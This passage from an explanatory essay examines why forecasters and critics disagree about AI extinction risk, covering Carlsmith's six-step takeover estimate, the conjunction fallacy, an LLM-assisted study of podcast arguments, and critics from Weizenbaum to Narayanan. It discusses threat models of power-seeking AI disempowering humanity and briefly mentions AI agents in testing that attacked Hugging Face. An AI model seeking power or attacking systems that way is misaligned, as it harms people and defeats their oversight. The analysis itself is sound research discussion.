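To get down to an estimate of 0.1%, skeptics would have to give the species comparison a weight of about 0.3%, which means being almost certain that it is irrelevant. One concerned participant similarly argued that several plausible comparisons should make people doubt a very confident starting point. A skeptic can reply that anyone can think of a frightening comparison, and that giving each one a weight of 10% would make almost every new technology seem likely to end the world. Both sides therefore need to explain why this comparison is better or worse than most.

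### Who has to prove it

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Skeptics thought this of the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it of the claim that people will stay safe alongside machines more intelligent than they are.

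Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about who should have to prove their case. One suggested that the concerned group relies on long theoretical arguments out of necessity rather than preference. In this reader's account, nobody has ever built a technology that could kill everyone, so skeptics can simply point to the past, while anyone who expects the future to be different has to explain how. Another reader accepted this explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned group, because complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. This second reader took an argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records as a strong sign that it isn't good enough.

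Superforecasters and domain experts have so far done about equally well in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. The second reader's point would be stronger if the superforecasters had done better. The institute hopes that questions resolving in 2030 will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-run dangers.

A burden of proof is a rule for making decisions, not a measure of how probable something is. A criminal court acquits when the prosecution fails to prove its case, even if the accused is probably guilty. Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol worked the same way, and the lack of proof of harm in 1925 did not make the petrol safe. A forecaster who hears a weak argument for an AI catastrophe should therefore stay close to their prior, but must still defend that prior.

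Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why some people trust theoretical arguments much more than others do. Professional training and social pressure may both contribute. Nobody measured diligence or openness to new experiences, but the researchers noticed that the skeptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open.

### Multiplying the steps

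Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was that too many separate things would have to happen before AI killed everyone. This objection rests on simple arithmetic. If an argument has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true when the earlier ones are, the chance that the whole argument is true is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 26%

If an argument has six steps, and each has a 50% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true is under 2%. An argument can therefore be convincing at every step and still probably be wrong.

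People often fail to notice this because details make a story easier to believe. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%. These can't both be right, because relations would be suspended in every future that includes both events. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Far fewer people commit it when asked how many out of 100 cases fit each description.

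A detailed scenario of an AI takeover may seem more likely than it is for the same reason. People who write down each step and its probability are less prone to the fallacy. Carlsmith did this in 2021 to reach his estimate of 5%, giving each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps are true.

| Step in Carlsmith's argument | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people will be able to build AI that is highly capable and makes its own plans | 65% |
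| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build safe versions than unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe versions will seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| They will permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Small differences at each step compound. A reader who put every figure ten points higher, and treated the last step as certain, would arrive at 13%, while one who put every figure ten points lower would arrive at 1.6%. Their conclusions would differ by a factor of eight, though they would disagree by at most 20 points about any step. To reach the skeptics' 0.1% in six steps, a reader would have to give each step about a 32% chance on average. Reaching the concerned group's 25% would take an average of about 79%.

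Multiplying probabilities can also make an event look much less likely than it is. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which comes to about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but using the same chance for every stage was a weakness, because a candidate who survives the first few is probably stronger than he looked and should have better chances at the later ones. With a 50% chance at the first stage and a 90% chance at each later stage he reached, Trump's overall chance would have been about 30%.

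The steps in an argument about AI may be linked in the same way. Developers who fail to notice that a system is dangerous are also more likely to fail to stop it. A single chain of events is also only one route to disaster. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18%.

The concerned group's main reply was that survival has many steps too. A participant with the alias Teshi called the skeptics' reasoning "default-success", because they list what would have to happen for humanity to die out and assume it will otherwise be fine. Teshi called the concerned group's reasoning "default-failure", because they list what would have to happen for humanity to survive. Developers would need to find a way to make AI safe, for example, and every leading company would need to use it. Calculated this way, the skeptics' own numbers lead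 to the opposite conclusion. If survival requires six such steps, each with an 80% chance, humanity has a 26% chance of surviving and a 74% chance of disaster.

The right list to start from depends on how the safeguards work together, and the arithmetic can't show that. If humanity needs all six, the chance of disaster is 74%. If any one of them is enough, and they fail independently, the chance of disaster is the chance that all six fail, which is 0.006%. So two people can agree on how reliable each safeguard is and still disagree about the chance of disaster by a factor of more than ten thousand. Most real systems are somewhere in between, since some safeguards back each other up and others share a weakness.

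The argument that CFCs would damage the ozone layer also had many steps, and it was right, but chemists could test most of them. Nobody can yet test the later steps of an argument about AI more capable than people, which is a better reason to doubt it than its length.

### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement among people who mostly never debated one another, unlike the participants in the Institute's project, who spent weeks explaining their views to each other. The study used transcripts of *Lex Fridman Podcast* episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is an American interview programme whose guests include many AI researchers and executives.

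The researchers used language models for most of the reading. Two models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, separately broke each guest's views on AI into conclusions and the premises that supported them. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared both versions with the source and produced a final one. The models sorted the premises into five types: claims about the present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgements.

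For existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. They then looked for the root disagreements in these pairs, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. If the speakers were equally likely to disagree about every type of claim, a type's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises.

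| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the present | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, and values for only a ninth.

LeCun and Yampolskiy's estimates of the risk from AI, zero and 99%, are as far apart as any, yet both men treat human extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually and that people will develop defences as they go, repairing and adding to them. He expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that will block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligent system forever would be like writing the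 most complex program in history and keeping it free of mistakes for a century or more. He says the safeguard must never fail because an existential risk allows no second chance.

Across all the AI topics in the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The pessimists' arguments were longer, as the skeptics in the Institute's project complained, but by less than half a premise.

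The result for existential risk depends partly on how the researchers sorted the claims. An earlier version of the study, from 2025, also titled *Why They Disagree*, had no separate type for forecasts. Koçak and colleagues describe facts and forecasts as the same kind of belief about different times. Together, they make up 49% of the premises and 45% of the root disagreements, so the imbalance disappears. Separating them is still useful because people can check a claim about the present now but have to wait to check a forecast.

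Guests on one podcast are also a narrow sample. The host chooses them, and people who agree to talk about AI for several hours may have unusually firm views. The thousands of pairs come from only 193 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, many of which appear in dozens of comparisons. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this overlap when they calculated how uncertain their figures were, but they could not correct for the people missing from the sample.

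Values are the hardest part of an argument to study in this way, because people often leave them out. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to infer. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements. A speaker who would accept a small risk of extinction in exchange for curing diseases sooner may never say so, and a model might wrongly assume that the speaker shares everyone else's priorities. Two people checked whether the models had represented 200 of the extracted arguments fairly, and had no reservations about 196 of them. However, a model can represent arguments fairly and still misjudge where two of them conflict.

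It is also unclear how well the method would detect a dispute about values. The debate over AI companions seems a good test, because people disagree about whether a relationship with a machine has any worth. Values made up 33.4% of the disagreements there and 25.6% of the premises, but with so few conclusions to compare, the difference could be due to chance.

Koçak and colleagues point out that the Institute's project also traced the disagreement to causes and forecasts rather than values. This somewhat supports their result, since the Institute used people instead of language models and gave them weeks to bring up anything they had left unsaid. But the Institute chose participants whose probability estimates differed and spent most of the project asking them for more estimates. It did not ask what risks they would accept for AI's benefits, or who should decide.

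## What technology critics look at

One of the first questions technology critics ask about a new machine is who should make the decisions. They also ask who will own it, what people will come to depend on it for, and what will change when millions of people use it at once. Critics can study these questions without knowing how intelligent the machine will become, which is one reason they and AI safety researchers often warn of different things.

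### Comparing cars with horses

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci of Princeton University thinks people misjudge a new technology because they treat it as a better version of something they already have. *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI* (Klenske, 2025) reports a talk in which she gave two examples. The Catholic Church expected the printing press to produce more Latin Bibles, but Martin Luther and others used it for pamphlets that helped to split the Church. When cars appeared, people asked whether cars were faster than horses and would frighten them. Tufekci says they should have discussed pollution, demand for oil and the growth of suburbs.

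In her view, people forget about scale. Replacing one horse with a car changes very little, but replacing 100,000 of them changes how a whole city works.

Scale can matter even when a machine's decisions are no worse than a person's. Suppose ten employers consider the same applicants, and each independently rejects half. Only about one applicant in a thousand will be rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same program, and it also rejects half, then half the applicants will be rejected by all ten.

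Tufekci thinks that whether AI is good enough to use at scale matters more than whether it is better than a person. Teachers set essays because the effort of writing them teaches students to think, and a chatbot removes that effort. In some classes, students now have to write on camera. If AI also makes videos and testimony untrustworthy, she fears that societies will turn to centralised surveillance to establish what is true. She worries about this more than about extinction, though she also told her audience that people, including her, are bad at predicting technology.

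The car example relies on hindsight. An observer in 1900 who thought about scale would have had many possible effects to consider, and couldn't have used Tufekci's rule to tell which of them would matter.

### Weizenbaum's secretary

Joseph Weizenbaum began to worry about computers because of ELIZA, a program he had written. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and rearranged the sentence by a fixed rule, so a remark about a boyfriend produced a reply about him. With one set of rules, it imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum described the program in *ELIZA* in 1966, hoping that readers would think less of it once they knew how it worked.

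People went on confiding in ELIZA after its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, told them that it understood nothing, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*).

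This is thin evidence for such a strong conclusion. In *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) found that Weizenbaum's best-known transcript, a conversation with an unnamed young woman, differs between versions and that somebody had edited it by hand. They think he probably assembled it from several conversations. They are confident that the secretary did use ELIZA, but she may just have wanted her boss to stop reading over her shoulder. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking that it understands them.

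The number of psychiatrists who urged Weizenbaum to develop ELIZA for treating patients disturbed him as much as the program's users did. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and saw nothing wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" some disorders. He feared that patients who confided in a computer would learn to see themselves as objects.

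His objection applied however intelligent computers became. He saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could reach, but thought this intelligence would always be alien in some human matters, because a computer does not grow up among people as a child does. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his distinction between deciding, which a program can do by calculation, and choosing, which takes human judgement. Someone who accepts this distinction can expect AI to become very capable and still oppose letting it judge a court case.

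Weizenbaum's other argument, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), was about the huge programs on which governments and armies had begun to rely. Teams wrote these programs over many years, and most of the programmers had left by the time a program came into use. He expected that decisions would follow rules nobody knew explicitly, and that nobody would dare to change the rules in case the whole system stopped working. Officials would then defer to "what the machine says", and nobody would be responsible. He started from Wiener's worry about an operator who understands too late to intervene, but Weizenbaum's concern was officials who have time to intervene and no longer think it is their job.

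Bruce Buchanan, an AI researcher at Stanford, raised several good objections to Weizenbaum's argument in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He pointed out that people sometimes want to be treated as less than whole persons, as when they cast an anonymous vote. Taken to extremes, the argument would also mean preferring the worst human decision-maker to the best program. Buchanan thought a program became less dangerous if it could show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions.

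He also objected to Weizenbaum's advice that scientists should give up projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", because that describes almost any research worth doing. Weizenbaum had just attacked recombinant DNA research on similar grounds in a letter to *Science*. The epidemics people feared from that work never came, so in this case his rule produced a false alarm.

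### Politics built into things

Langdon Winner looked for a technology's effects in its design, before anyone had used or misused it. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) gives the example of the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, some only nine feet above the kerb. Citing a biography of Robert Moses, who had them built, Winner says Moses wanted to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall, and so exclude the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on them to reach places like Jones Beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed this story, noting that the parkways banned buses anyway and that buses could reach the beach by other roads.

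Winner's tomato harvester is a better example because nobody planned its effects on farmers and workers. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picked a whole row of tomatoes in one pass and saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Someone who asked which farms could afford the harvester, rather than only whether it worked, might have foreseen these losses.

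Winner argued that choosing a technology is like passing a law. People have the most freedom at the start, before money and habit fix their choice in place. Collingridge made the same argument that year. Winner thought some technologies leave people little choice even at the design stage. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command under any kind of government. He expected something similar if power stations ran on recycled plutonium, because the fear of theft would justify background checks, wiretaps and perhaps martial law.

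### Technology as a system

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought it was a mistake to examine machines one at a time. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he observed that the search for the most efficient method had spread from factories into government, education and even sport. He called these methods collectively "technique". In his view, each new method creates problems that people solve with further methods, so technique grows without anyone directing it. He expected people to adapt to technique more than they adapted it to themselves.

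Neil Postman, an American critic of television and computers, said in a 1998 talk that technological change "is not additive; it is ecological". He gave the example of the printing press, which he said changed Europe as a whole. In *Technopoly* (1992) he argued that computers mainly benefited large organisations, while ordinary people had become easier to track and more mystified by the decisions made about them.

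Ellul's argument is the hardest of these to test because he would count people as having adapted to technique whether they welcomed a new machine or resisted it and then gave in. Postman's claims are more useful to a forecaster because they could have proved wrong, for instance if people had become harder to track.

### How the older predictions turned out

Critics also made claims that can now be checked. Weizenbaum phrased some of his as questions, but left little doubt about the answers he expected.

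| Claim | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum, 1972: doctors and chemists may converse with computers by about 1980 | This took until the language models of the 2020s | Wrong on timing by about 40 years |
| Weizenbaum, 1972: only governments and very large companies may be able to use computer networks | Billions of people use the internet | Wrong |
| Weizenbaum, 1972: speech recognition will serve mainly for spying | Spy agencies use it, but so does anyone who dictates a message | Partly right |
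| Winner, 1980: widespread use of plutonium fuel will cost people civil liberties | France has used it for decades, with heavy security but no martial law | Mostly wrong so far |
| Postman, 1992: large organisations will find ordinary people easier to track | Phones and websites record where people go and what they read | Right |

The critics were least accurate about what computers would be able to do and who would get to use them, and more accurate about what powerful organisations would do with them. But these five claims are a small selection from a large body of writing, so they can't show how often critics are right.

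### Attachment, bias and power

Weizenbaum's observation about attachment has held up better than his evidence for it. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back within days. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people. A test on a few hundred people could easily miss something this rare, which is Tufekci's point about scale.

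It is harder to tell whether attachment does harm. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with 981 people, those who used a chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

Weizenbaum also couldn't see how a computer could cure anyone. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had designed for therapy. Eight weeks after the trial began, the symptoms of users with depression were about half as severe on average, a much larger improvement than in a waiting-list group. Weizenbaum would presumably have repeated his remark about lobotomy, since the trial did not measure whether patients came to see themselves as objects.

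Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) that language models would absorb the prejudices in the web pages they learned from. In 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested for one such bias by having AI models summarise the care records of 617 older people, along with copies that differed only in the person's sex. Google's Gemma described men's needs in more serious terms than women's, but Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. The bias critics predicted is therefore real, but it depends on the model, and developers may be able to reduce it.

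Bender and colleagues also thought that the cost of training large models would shut out poorer researchers. According to Stanford University's AI Index, companies made nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. But power has not gathered in one place, since in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model nearly as good as the best American ones and let anyone download it. Companies also control what outsiders can learn, as METR found when it studied Anthropic.

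### What language models supposedly could not do

Critics have a worse record when they say what AI cannot do. A year before the parrots paper, Bender and Alexander Koller gave GPT-2, an early language model, the words "Three plus five equals" to complete. It failed, and they wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper. GPT-3 was also trained only to predict text, and it added two-digit numbers correctly every time in OpenAI's tests.

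"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" made the more philosophical claim that text from a language model is "not grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world", or any model of the reader's mind. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2022 by training a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model had never seen a board, but the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the model's next moves changed to match.

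The Othello experiment shows that a system trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can form a model of whatever produced the sequence. Bender and colleagues inferred too much from the training method about what such systems could not contain. Othello is a very small domain, though, and the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot means what it says.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warned about bias, and that warning held up despite this mistake because a model can repeat prejudices from its training text whether or not it has a model of the world. Other warnings do depend on what a model can do. A reader who learned from the paper to expect only "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" would have been well prepared for biased summaries of care records but not for agents that broke into Hugging Face.

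### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will change the world, but slowly. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet. A new method first has to become a useful product, then people have to adopt it and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

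Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow adoption of AI gives people time to keep control of it. Hospitals and airlines adopt new software cautiously because mistakes are expensive and regulators oversee them. They also doubt that intelligence alone brings power, since a clever system can do only what its access and surroundings allow. They would rather governments made society more resilient to shocks than tried to stop AI from spreading.

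The strongest reply is that AI's effects may not depend on how quickly customers adopt it. An AI company can use its own models to speed up its research as soon as they are good enough. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up is some evidence that this has begun. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so slow adoption by other companies would not have prevented the attack. Scott Alexander, a writer who worked on *AI 2027*, adds that people adopt AI faster than institutions do. For example, doctors began asking chatbots about patients without waiting for their hospitals to approve it.

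Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the attack did limited damage and that ordinary security measures would have helped. They can also argue that faster progress on well-defined tasks is not the same as faster change in the world. The history of electricity can't settle whether one will lead to the other, because electric motors could not help redesign factories, as AI might.

In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and several of those behind *AI 2027* published a joint article. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds a system that can do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They therefore disagree mainly about how soon such a system will arrive, and whether companies will build it before the rest of the economy has adapted.

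### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Many critics doubt warnings of extinction and also think the warnings do damage. The AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that governments pass only so many laws each year and that academics can't study every risk at once. Making extinction a global priority would therefore take attention from surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers. It could also produce the wrong laws. For example, if a government tried to prevent an AI from escaping by stopping companies from releasing their models to the public, it might make AI less transparent and help monopolies.

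Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about present harms such as discrimination, and others about AI's benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern in every group.

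The experiments are good evidence that members of the public can worry about present harms and extinction at the same time, but only weak evidence about Richards and colleagues' main point, because participants didn't have to divide limited time or money between the two, as legislators do. To test the claim properly, a researcher would have to examine whether grants and laws about present harms became rarer as talk of extinction grew, and then rule out other causes.

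### Objections to speculating about the future

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised a more basic objection in 2007, during the debate over nanotechnology. He criticized what he called speculative ethics, in which a writer begins by saying that if a technology ever becomes possible, it will have certain consequences. A few pages later the writer drops the "if" and treats the consequences as demanding action now. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply this objection to AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and found bold claims with little support, such as the assumption that AI will become conscious and fear its own death. Few of the papers discussed who would own the AI, where its electricity would come from, or what governments would be doing in the meantime.

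The review criticises those papers fairly, but it may have missed the strongest arguments because Bareis and colleagues searched only two databases of academic journals. They acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. The argument from instrumental convergence, for instance, does not require a machine to be conscious. They also make a mistake about power, which is their subject, when they name the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped to bring fears of extinction into the centre of American policy. He is one of the best-known opponents of those fears.

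People who defend thinking ahead, which philosophers call anticipatory ethics, accept much of Nordmann's complaint but answer that a careful writer can keep claims conditional. The writer takes an ability that AI might plausibly gain, places it in society as it is now, and asks which hazards would become more likely. For example, if AI agents start to shop and book travel for people, whoever controls the agents could gain power over both customers and shops. This analysis doesn't predict that such agents will arrive, but designers can use it in advance. Waiting is riskier with AI than with most products, because a company can send a new model to millions of people in a single software update.

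Defenders of anticipation cite early work on algorithmic bias as a success. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru showed that commercial programs misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women in photographs far more often than that of lighter-skinned men, and the companies improved the programs. The defenders credit such work for the fact that biased algorithms have done less harm than people feared. They may be right, but the harm might have been smaller than feared anyway, and the outcome would look the same either way.

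The method becomes less reliable as the imagined AI becomes less like today's. Some defenders think the method can still work for AI that transforms every part of society, because the same few companies will probably build that AI by extending their current techniques. Others think nobody can say anything useful about machines so different from any that exist.

Richards and colleagues reason in this conditional way, although they want extinction to get less attention. They argue that AI would need people until machines ran the mines, chip factories and power stations it depends on, and that people would have a chance to intervene at each step towards this. Someone who fears extinction may reply that an AI could persuade or pay people to do that work, but that is a claim about workers, companies and money, which critics have long studied.
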